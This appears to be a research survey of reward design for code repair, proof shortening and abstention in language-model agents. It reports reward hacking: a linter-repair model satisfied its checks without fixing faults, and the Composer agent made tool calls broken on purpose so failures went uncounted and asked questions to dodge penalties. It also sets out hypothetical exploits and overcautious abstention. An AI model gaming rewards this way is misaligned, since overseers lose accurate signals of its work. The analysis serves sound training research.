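Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways to train the same model. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy the reference repairs. In the second method, the model generated eight repairs per program and learned to imitate the three passing ones closest to the reference. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained it to prefer the closest passing repair over the furthest one. They tested each model on the kinds of fault it had seen in training and on 20 new kinds. The last column gives each model's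 score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own closest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

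The model that copied reference repairs had mostly learned to undo particular faults. Its low excess on new faults means little, because the average covers only passing repairs and the model failed on more than half of the programs. Reinforcement learning had about the same pass rate as the other two methods but roughly half the excess, and it was the only method that didn't lower the general score. Its larger number of attempts per program doesn't explain this, because with eight attempts instead of 16, the model passed on 76.3% of the programs with an excess of 0.030.

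The team also changed the reward and measured the results on new faults.

| Reward | Passed | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

Surprisingly, a reward for edit size alone produced more working repairs than a reward for correctness. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they built their data, in which a correct solution is one with minimal edits. A model that learns to make one tiny, plausible change will often fix the injected fault. This can't be the whole explanation, because returning the broken program unchanged gives a lower edit distance than any repair. The edit-only run presumably kept some penalty for failing the tests, since otherwise the model should have learned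 to return its input. Either way, we can infer little from this result about real bugs, where the size of an edit is a much weaker clue to whether it is right.

Including cognitive complexity in the reward increased complexity instead of reducing it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the measure is too coarse for such local repairs. Most small edits don't change the number of branches, so they get the same score.

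Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, is a better test of generality. Zhu and colleagues used bugs confined to a single method. Training reduced the average number of tokens a 4-billion-parameter model changed from 51.9 to 35.3, and its excess from 0.114 to 0.060. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. The tendency to make smaller edits therefore carried over to another language and to bugs that people had written. But after training, the smaller model repaired only 7.0% of the bugs (7.4% before) and the larger one 14.5% (14.9% before). The repaired bugs are presumably the easier ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the training affects repairs that need many lines.

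### A penalty without a reference repair

Outside such experiments, there is usually no reference repair to compare with. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared each repair with the model's other correct repairs of the same program. They worked with Python and Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and created training data by having the model itself put bugs into correct programs.

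They first showed that training for correctness alone can make over-editing worse. A 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Verilog rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. On Python, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, while the share of small correct repairs fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. Evidently, a model can pass more easily by rewriting most of a program than by finding the fault.

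The method penalizes the size of a repair as Arora and Zanette penalized the length of reasoning. It measures size by edit cost, the number of changed lines divided by the length of the broken program. A wrong repair earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty of at most β. The penalty applies only when enough of the repairs in a group are correct. In the main Python setting, β was 0.05 and the threshold was 80%, which means at least seven correct repairs in a group of eight.

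A correct repair therefore earns at least 0.95, always more than a wrong one. If seven of the eight repairs are correct, the group average is about 0.85, so training reinforces even the largest correct repair. If all eight are correct, the small size of β makes no difference, as with length penalties. Almost all of the training signal for smaller repairs must come from programs that the model already repairs every time, where favouring smaller repairs is least likely to make it less accurate.

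| 7-billion-parameter model | Passed, Python | Correct and small, Python | Passed, Verilog | Correct and small, Verilog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| With the edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The penalty removed nearly all the over-editing without lowering the pass rate. The accuracy threshold seems to have contributed little. When Ke and colleagues applied the same penalty to every correct Python repair, regardless of the group's accuracy, the model passed on 90.7% of the 164 test programs and made small correct repairs on 81.7%. The pass rate with the threshold differed by less than one program. The penalty's strength, β, mattered more. Raising it to 0.25 lowered the pass rate to 88.8% and the share of small correct repairs to 77.9%.

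After training with the edit penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model was more reliable on a single attempt, but its attempts were less varied. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts on Python was 81.1%, compared with 88.4% after training for correctness alone and 86.5% before training.

Because the reward compares a repair with the model's other attempts, it also can't detect waste that all of them share. If every correct repair adds the same unnecessary check, none of them is penalized for it. Zhu and colleagues' reward would penalize the check, but only because they know the reference.

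Ke and colleagues give an example of why a small edit can be safer. A function should round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The broken version rounds halves the wrong way. The model trained with the edit penalty fixed it by swapping two calls. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function in about half as many lines, but its version turns −14.5 into −14. Ke and colleagues also criticise the rewrite for not handling empty input, but the original has the same problem. It has a branch for an empty string, but would crash before reaching it because it first tries to convert the string to a number. The small repair kept this useless branch, which a penalty on changes would encourage.

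### Counting patches in industrial code

ByteDance's lint repair system uses a cruder measure. Its model writes a repair as one or more blocks, each containing a piece of existing code and its replacement. Li and colleagues expect one block per warning, and the main terms of their reward are

reward = 0.3 if the code compiles + 0.7 if the warning is also gone − 0.1 for each surplus block

They trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on 2,271 warnings in the Go language. Without the penalty for surplus blocks, the model fixed 84.0% of the warnings, and 7.62% of its repairs had more blocks than warnings. With a penalty of 0.1, it fixed 84.7%, and the share of repairs with surplus blocks fell to 1.72%.

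But the number of blocks is a poor measure of the size of the edit. A single block can replace an entire function, and a model could avoid the penalty by merging several needless edits into one. Li and colleagues also measured redundancy by counting blocks, so their result doesn't rule this out. They describe an oversized repair that a developer rejected. The linter had warned that a number might be too large for its type, but the patch also reworded an error message and added a return statement. They then restricted edits to the places that the warning concerned, which limits which code the model may change as well as how many blocks it writes.

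### Smaller for the wrong reason

Li and colleagues also observed reward hacking early in training, when the reward depended only on the compiler and the linter. Their model tended to make changes that satisfied both without fixing the fault, though they don't say how often. In response, they collected about 4,000 repairs that developers had made to their own code and replaced the 0.7 for a clean scan with 0.7 times the similarity between the model's repair and the developer's. This gives the model a better target, but a sound repair that looks different from the developer's now earns less.

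The most obvious way to exploit the original reward is to suppress the warning. Many linters skip a line if it has a suppression comment. A patch that adds such a comment compiles, removes the warning and needs one block, so it would earn the full reward of 1. Li and colleagues don't report that their model did this, and a simple filter could block such patches. A penalty on edit size would make this exploit more attractive, since a single comment is shorter than nearly any real fix. Zhu and colleagues' measure ignores comments, so it would count the patch as no change.

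Fixes that remove only the symptom are a similar danger and harder to filter out. Suppose one function returns a bad value and another crashes on it. Correcting the first function takes 40 tokens, while adding a check to the second that skips the bad value takes six. If the tests check only for the crash, a penalty on edit size favours the six-token check. This problem rarely shows up in data with injected faults, because the true repair there is nearly always the smallest. A penalty that appears to make a model better at locating faults in such data could teach it to hide them in a real repository, but none of these experiments tests for this.

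A model might also compress its code. Ke and colleagues count lines because developers review changes line by line, and point out that changing "a = b" to "a = c" alters one token in three but the whole meaning of the line. Under a line count, a model could pack a long calculation into one dense line. A token count largely prevents this, though it still favours a short obscure expression over a longer clear one. Zhu and colleagues' results give some evidence against compression, since added complexity fell from 0.677 under the correctness-only reward to 0.185 as excess also fell.

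The most serious risk is that a model omits safeguards, and Zhu and colleagues' formula directly rewards this. The excess can be negative, which raises the reward above 0.1. Suppose the proper repair of a 100-token function corrects one token and restores a 30-token safety check, but the tests cover only the corrected token. The reference repair has a distance of 31/130, or 0.24. A model that corrects only the token has a distance of 0.01 and an excess of −0.23, so it earns 0.33, while the complete repair earns 0.1.

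This could have happened in the training data. Some of the injected faults remove a check for an edge case. Most programs contained several faults, and a program counted as broken if the tests caught any of them. The model that copied reference repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference in 21.3% of its correct repairs of new faults, compared with 8.5% across all methods. Some of these may be valid shorter fixes, and others may leave a fault that the tests miss. Treating a negative excess as zero would remove the bonus for leaving something out, but the model still wouldn't be rewarded for restoring a missing check until somebody writes a test for it.

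### Proofs that a checker settles completely

Machine-checked proofs avoid most of these problems. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user states a theorem precisely, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Shortening a program can break behaviour that its tests don't cover, but a shortened proof that the checker accepts still establishes the same theorem.

AI systems trained only to find valid proofs tend to write very long ones. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 4,357-line proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof has 16 times as many characters as the informal version. *Lean Census* (2026) finds a smaller difference across whole libraries. The median proof has 22 to 49 tokens in AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in human-written ones.

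Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs with the reward

reward = (old length − new length) ÷ old length

An invalid proof, or one longer than the original, earns 0. The reward does not have to balance correctness against size, because a failed attempt leaves the old proof in place. Reinforcement learning raised the average reduction from a single attempt on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, to 63.6%, compared with 49.0% for a version trained only by repeated fine-tuning on its own successes. With 32 attempts, the fine-tuned version did slightly better, at 72.3% against 70.9%, because reinforcement learning had made the attempts less varied. Gu and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned version for their best results, running it for eight rounds that each started from the shortened proof of the round before. This reduced proofs by an average of 87.9%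 on miniF2F and 57.2% on problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

With a complete checker, it is also possible to test directly whether a step is needless. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that removes one step at a time and keeps the deletion if the proof remains valid. After each success it starts again, since one deletion can make another possible. The same procedure applied to a program with ordinary tests would delete every safeguard the tests don't cover.

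The guarantee holds only if the statement stays the same and the proof is complete. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof, and one of its automatic search commands suggests it when the search fails. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, note that a proof using "sorry" would appear to take the least effort. Their system rejects "sorry" and any change to the statement.

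Shortening a proof can make it slower to check, because a step that isn't needed for the result may still save a lot of work. Most of Gu and colleagues' shortened proofs ran faster, but one went from 0.9 to 10.8 seconds and another from 4.9 to 74.6. The second proof tries up to 71 values for each of two numbers. The original first applied a quick test that eliminated 69 of the 71 values of the first number. The proof was valid without that test, so the model removed it, and Lean then had to search all the combinations. When Gu and colleagues minimised Lean's own count of computing effort instead of length, none of the miniF2F proofs became slower. The average proof was then 96 tokens long, compared with 75 when they minimised length and 334 originally.

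Later work supports measuring both a proof's length and the effort needed to check it. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, find that a proof's length only weakly predicts how long it takes to compile, because some short commands start long searches. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, reports that one batch of shortened proofs made the whole library take 5.4% longer to build, although it used less memory. Rao and colleagues entered a competition that gives equal weight to length, checking effort and compatibility with other versions of Lean. They had an existing model propose rewrites, without training it further, and kept only those that improved the combined score. Across 60 problems, proofs became about 80% shorter and took about 83% less effort to check.

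It is less clear whether shorter proofs are easier to read. Rao and colleagues' model cut one proof from 1,754 tokens to 27 by using a theorem already in Lean's library, of which the problem was an instance. A mathematician would probably find that version more informative. But Gu and colleagues' model also replaced a long argument with a single command that makes Lean solve the arithmetic, which confirms the result without explaining it. The AI-written proofs in *Lean Census* contain more intermediate claims than human ones, 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64. Some of those claims are clutter, but others may be what a reader needs to follow the argument, and a reward for shorter proofs encourages removing both kinds whenever the proof still checks.

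## Tasks where the right answer is to change nothing

An empty patch is sometimes the right response to a bug report, because somebody may have already fixed the fault, for example after another user reported it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates can make up to 49% of all bug reports. An unsupervised agent that receives a report of a fixed bug should confirm that the bug is gone and leave the code unchanged.

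### Bugs that are already fixed

Gloaguen and colleagues built the FixedBench benchmark from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the original report, but the code already contains the developers' fix. The agent succeeds if its patch is empty, not counting changes to tests, comments and documentation. Success is fairly easy in the main experiment, since the agent can run the code and the latest entry in the project's history is the fix.

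The five models tested still made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias, a tendency to act when the right choice is to do nothing. They then gave two of the models four prompts, and ran the same prompts on the original, unfixed bugs as a check.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6, left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini, left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6, solved real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini, solved real bugs |
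|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Asking the agent to reproduce the bug before changing anything had no effect on Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The instruction helped only when it also explicitly allowed the agent to leave the code alone. The expanded instruction did not make either model worse at fixing real bugs.

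More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest. That 4.3-point gap is smaller than the 5.3-point gap between the highest-effort run and the main experiment, which used the same effort and got 60.5%. Better evidence helped more. With the plain report, the rates rose to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini when the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, and fell to 50.0% and 52.5% when the models lacked the project's history and a working setup.

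Gloaguen and colleagues also had a language model label what Sonnet did in each run. They emphasise that agents often edit even after recognising that the bug is gone. With the plain report, however, Sonnet recognised the fix in only 25.7% of the runs where it changed the code, compared with 90.8% of those where it left the code alone. It apparently made most of the needless changes without knowing that the bug was gone. The reproduction prompt raised recognition from 68.0% of all runs to 79.5%, but Sonnet left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it changed code that it had recognised as fixed. With explicit permission to stop, it recognised the fix in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. The labels are approximate, since the labelling model found 75% of the behaviours that human annotators had marked.

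Of the runs with needless changes, 87.1% modified code unrelated to the report. ETH SRI, the research group behind the benchmark, describes an extreme case from an earlier version of the experiment. GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had fixed the reported issue, then changed another part of the code to fix a bug that didn't exist. The earlier version included tasks from less well-known projects, and GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 24% of them with its standard prompt. The absolute rates evidently depend a lot on the tasks and setup, but the prompts had a similar effect. The rate was 30% when the prompt asked the agent only to reproduce the issue and 77% when it also allowed the agent to stop.

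Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, repeated the test with four other models on ten tasks, five times each. Each model submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of runs. It submitted a patch every time on real bugs, so it could partly tell the two situations apart. These rates may overstate the problem, because Mehta seems to count any patch that isn't empty, including one that only adds a test. In FixedBench, 69.2% of Sonnet's successful runs added a test.

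Developers see the same behaviour in practice. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of comments by automated code reviewers, classifies comments about problems that the code already handles as missed existing fixes. In one case, an agent warned about a possible input error, and the developer replied that the check was four lines above.

### Bugs that are half fixed

An agent could get a perfect score on FixedBench by never editing anything. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore made a second set of 150 tasks, in which the code contains a failed repair by a weaker model. The bug report still applies, so leaving the code alone is wrong.

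When the code contained a failed repair and still needed fixing, Sonnet left it unchanged in 70.7% of cases with the plain report, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3%. The prompt that had worked best on already fixed bugs raised these error rates to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet solved 8.7% of the tasks with the plain report and 6.0% with the other prompt. It solved 27.3% of the same tasks when the code did not contain the failed repair.

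Most of that loss seems to come from cases where Sonnet left the code unchanged. It edited the code in 29.3% of cases and solved 8.7% of all cases, so about 30% of its edits worked, which is close to its success rate without the failed repair. This comparison is rough because Sonnet may have edited the easier cases.

Both models also left half-fixed code alone more often than fully fixed code. The two sets contain different tasks, but a simple bias towards action is unlikely to produce this result. More likely, the agents are bad at judging whether a patch works, and often accept a plausible recent one without testing it properly. A reward for leaving code alone would not improve their judgment.

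### Mistaken complaints about working code

Sometimes an agent writes working code and a user then complains that it is wrong. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested this with simulated users who sent mistaken complaints without naming a failing case. On one coding benchmark, four Gemini models made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints.

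Tests would have missed most of the needless edits. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited files after 80.0% of the mistaken complaints but broke a requirement that had been met only 5.0% of the time. For Gemini 4.0 Argon, the rates were 57.9% and 7.9%.

In Bui's remedy, which doesn't involve training, the agent writes down its main claims about the code, the checks that support each one and how confident it is before it reads the user's reply. If the complaint is vague and the claim is well supported, the agent keeps the code and asks which case failed. Unnecessary edits fell to between 22.9% and 50.0%.

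The record helps much more if the agent writes it before reading the complaint. In a separate experiment with reports and calculations, mistaken complaints led agents to spoil 54.7% of good drafts. Writing the record first reduced this to 12.0%, while writing the same record after reading the complaint reduced it only to 45.3%.

Telling an agent to stand firm has much the same drawback as telling it that it may stop. With such rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. With the written record, it attempted a repair after all 11 valid reports. These coding experiments are small, with about 20 tasks in the main comparison, and all the models come from one company. Still, they suggest that restraint works better when it depends on what the agent has already checked.

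### Whether the training data are to blame

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the action bias comes from reinforcement learning in which nearly every task requires a change. Published training recipes fit this description. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *FrogNano* (2026), which both cover training coding agents, keep a task only if its tests fail on the original code and pass after the reference change. An outdated bug report can't meet this condition, because its tests pass before the agent does anything. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) has an equivalent rule for agents that operate a computer, requiring the untouched starting state to score 0. Under these rules, doing nothing never earns the reward for completing a task.

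Designers have a good reason for such rules, because an untouched program passes every test of its old behaviour. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to move whole programs to a new language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the programs do. In 30 of 520 runs, the agent preserved the behaviour by skipping the migration, and only a separate check for the migration caught this.

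It is much less certain that these training tasks cause the bias. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that attempts with no edit fell during training from eight to four on a 500-task test set (1.6% to 0.8%), which is an improvement because those tasks need an edit. Models also differ in ways that the explanation doesn't predict. In the earlier version of FixedBench, GLM-5 and the Claude models left the code alone about half the time, and most others did so less than 30% of the time. According to ETH SRI, these differences correlated with how readily a model pushes back against nonsensical requests, not with how well it codes. A bug report is also normally a request for a change, so a model trained to do what users ask might edit the code even if it had never trained on bug fixing.

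Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to train the same model with and without outdated bug reports and compare the results. The closest training tasks are probably some of those by Luo and colleagues, which only ask the agent to run a command and require it to leave every file unchanged. But the instructions for those tasks make clear that the user doesn't want an edit, whereas an agent given an outdated report has to find out that no edit is needed. The training examples in which an agent should call no tools are similar, and their effect is also untested.

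Older work on bug detection gives some indirect evidence. *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair* (2019) trained its model on both faulty and correct programs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) showed that including correct programs is not enough. A detector trained on equal numbers of faulty and correct functions did almost perfectly on similar data, but only 3% of its warnings were right when it was tested on real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code.

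If there are 2,000 correct functions for every faulty one, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of the correct ones raises 20 false alarms per bug. In work by He and colleagues, adding a second stage of training with realistic proportions, for example 626 real bugs among about 119,000 correct functions, greatly improved precision. Their detectors learned from labelled examples, not rewards, but the proportion of no-change tasks probably matters for agents too.

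### A fine for not stopping

A related reward discourages further edits once a repair works. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, trained small models to repair short Python programs with one editing command per turn. After each command, the model sees the new code and any test failures. An EXIT command ends the attempt. The reward for each turn combines three terms:

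- +1 if the tests now pass and did not pass before
- −0.5 if the command is malformed
- −0.5 if the tests already passed and the model did not choose EXIT

The smallest model solved 7.8% of the tasks after this training, compared with 1.3% when the untrained model answered directly. The largest model did worse after training, solving 21.7% compared with 33.4% before. Rainone and colleagues did not separately test the penalty for not stopping, so its contribution is unknown.

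The penalty also leaves a loophole if it applies only while the tests pass. After a successful repair, the model could break the code again, losing 0.5, and then repair it to earn another 1, for a net gain of 0.5. With a limit of ten turns, a model that solves the task on the first turn could repeat this cycle four times and then exit with a total of 3, instead of the 1 it would earn by stopping at once. Rainone and colleagues do not report that this happened. A penalty larger than 1 would prevent it. A task reward based on the change in the share of tests passed would also prevent it, because breaking the code would lose as much as repairing it gains, but they tried this reward and found it less effective.

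Every training task started with broken code, so exiting immediately was never right. The same reward would work on correct code, where exiting immediately earns 0 and any edit loses 0.5. But the model sees the test results after every edit, so it only has to learn to stop when the failures disappear. An agent with an outdated bug report has to decide what to test and whether the result is enough to tell if the code needs a change.

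### Mixing in tasks that need no change

Adding no-change tasks to the training data means that the null action sometimes earns the full reward, and an agent could exploit this by never editing. Suppose a share f of the tasks needs no change, and an agent that always edits solves a share s of the rest. Suppose also that a correct result earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The two habits then have these average rewards:

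always abstaining = f

always editing = s × (1 − f)

Always abstaining earns more when

f > s ÷ (1 + s)

The threshold is 23% for an agent that solves 30% of the real bugs, 41% for one that solves 70%, and about 5% for one that solves 5%. A mixture that is safe late in training could therefore teach an agent to do nothing if used early on.

An agent that investigates does better than one that always abstains or always edits. With f and s both at 30%, an agent that recognises 80% of the outdated reports and still solves 30% of the real bugs earns an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for always abstaining and 0.21 for always editing. But if a model can't yet distinguish the tasks, training pushes it towards whichever of those two habits earns more reward. Once it submits only empty patches, it gets stuck doing so, like the models that stopped calling tools.

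Reducing the reward for a correct empty patch does not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction, as it does with small length penalties. The division also shifts the threshold. If s is 30% and the model abstains half the time, the push towards abstaining becomes the stronger one when about 30% of tasks need no change, instead of 23%. The trainer therefore has to control the share of such tasks, probably starting low and raising it as the agent solves more real bugs.

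The mixture also needs half-fixed bugs. If it contained only untouched and fully fixed code, the agent could learn to stop whenever a recent commit mentions the problem. It would score well in training but leave failed repairs in place. The best material would probably pair each bug report with three versions of the code: untouched, half fixed and fixed. Using equal numbers of each would make f one third, which is above the threshold unless the agent can solve at least half of the tasks that need a change. Training on user complaints would need both valid and mistaken ones to prevent a similar shortcut.

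*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to measure progress on a mixture of tasks that do and don't call for action. The tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and choosing at random without looking at the task scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. A trainer could likewise reward an agent only when it handles every version of a bug report correctly, though the agent would rarely get that reward early in training.

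The check for an empty patch would need to be stricter before it could serve as a reward. FixedBench ignores files without a code extension, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but in training an agent could change the program's behaviour through a configuration file and still count as having changed nothing. Many of the prompts should also leave out the permission to stop, since the aim is for the agent to consider stopping without being told that it may.

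An empty patch also doesn't show whether the agent investigated or just gave up. The trainer has both the faulty and the fixed code, so it could require an agent that changes nothing to submit a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. Such a test would be hard to write without looking at the problem. On half-fixed code, a good test for the reported bug would fail, showing the agent that work remained. Sonnet already added tests in most of its successful runs, so the requirement would mainly reward a habit that some models have.

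## Rewards that teach refusing, asking or staying silent

Models can often decline to act when they are unsure. They can answer "I don't know", ask the user a question, refuse a request or show nothing. Suppose acting earns b when it is right and costs c when it is wrong, while silence earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, then

expected reward of acting = p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when

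p > c ÷ (b + c)

To maximize its expected reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 and silence earns 0, the threshold is 20% when the penalty for a mistake is 0.25, 50% when it is 1, and 90% when it is 9. More generally, if a right answer earns b, a mistake loses c and silence earns s, the threshold is (c + s) ÷ (b + c). A designer can therefore encourage silence by rewarding it or by penalizing mistakes.

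The threshold changes smoothly with the penalty for a mistake, c, but the number of questions the model answers may change abruptly if it has a similar chance of being right on many of them. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 20 questions, 45% on 60 and 5% on 20. With c at 0.80, the threshold is 44.4%, so the model should answer 80 questions and will get about 46 right and 34 wrong. With c at 0.85, the threshold is 45.9%, so it should answer only 20, with about 19 right and one wrong. The best total reward falls only from 18.8 to 18.15, so a trainer watching the reward would hardly notice that the model had stopped answering most questions.

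### A code completer that learned to stay quiet

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, and bad suggestions are distracting. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how they trained the Tab model on users' reactions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day.

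They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At a 30% chance the expected reward is 0.05, and at 20% it is −0.05. If the reward for a rejection were −0.5, the threshold would be 40%. The reward they actually use is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size and further suggestions elsewhere in the code. With the simple version, an accepted closing bracket would earn as much as an accepted function, which would encourage the model to stick to short, obvious completions.

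The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the reduction was almost entirely in rejected ones. Some of the improvement may come from better predictions rather than better decisions about when to stay silent.

A separate filter could also hide weak suggestions. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 outside analysis that found GitHub Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs and showed nothing when that model's score was below 15%. They preferred to train Tab itself because it already has a detailed internal representation of the code, but changing the threshold then requires more training. Silence also produces no data, since users can't accept a suggestion they never see. If Tab mistakenly became silent in some situation, it would have little chance to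 learn that users wanted a suggestion there.

### Questions as a way to avoid a penalty

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor used a similar method to train Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of Composer every five hours. The agent found two ways to avoid negative rewards.

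At first, the trainers discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count. The trainers fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't publish the new formula.

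If a question earns 0 and ends the scored part of the task, asking has the same reward as staying silent. Suppose b and c are both 1, so a right edit earns 1 and a wrong edit loses 1. An edit with a 40% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.2. Asking earns 0, so the agent does better to ask, even if the answer won't help it.

The obvious remedy is to charge a price q for each question. Suppose the user's answer would raise the chance of a correct edit from p to p′, and the agent will make the edit either way. Asking is then worthwhile if

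(p′ − p) × (b + c) > q

With b and c at 1, a question that raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% adds 0.6 to the expected reward, while one that raises it from 95% to 97% adds 0.04. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent would ask the first but not the second. If the penalty were 0.7, it would guess instead of asking either one.

A penalty for asking doesn't by itself stop the agent from using questions to avoid work. With a penalty of 0.1, a pointless question earns −0.1, while an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average. The reward therefore has to cover the work that follows the user's answer. If the answer raises the chance of success to 90%, asking and then editing earns 0.7 on average. If the answer doesn't help, asking and then editing earns −0.3, so the agent would do better to edit immediately, or to stop if stopping carries no penalty.

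### Questions that the model can't answer

Most tests of factual knowledge give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer then costs nothing, the threshold is zero, and the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine use this kind of grading and give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes that each question should state a confidence target t and a penalty for mistakes of

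penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

This is the threshold formula solved for c when b is 1. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives 9. For a target of 75%, the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. Stating the target in the prompt lets the same model answer cautiously for one user and freely for another.

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining on its knowledge test. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The lowest rate on the current version of the test,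 *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at particular effort settings.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A model that knows a lot can therefore guess often when it doesn't know the answer and still make few mistakes overall. The hallucination rate would be a poor reward by itself, because a model could bring it to zero by never answering.

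Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with the same three scores, +1, 0 and −1, and compared them with models trained on a two-level reward that gave −1 for both mistakes and abstentions. The table shows results, averaged over four tests, for an 8-billion-parameter model that could read retrieved documents.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
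| Two levels | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-level reward led to 28.9 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the two-level reward, but also 7.8 points fewer right ones. Without the documents, wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5% and right answers from 36.7% to 31.0%.

In group-relative training, an abstention's advantage before rescaling is the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones, divided by the group size. In a group of eight with one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.375. A group discourages abstention only if it has more right answers than wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group that contains a right answer as discouraging it.

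They also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, the set of questions they trained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
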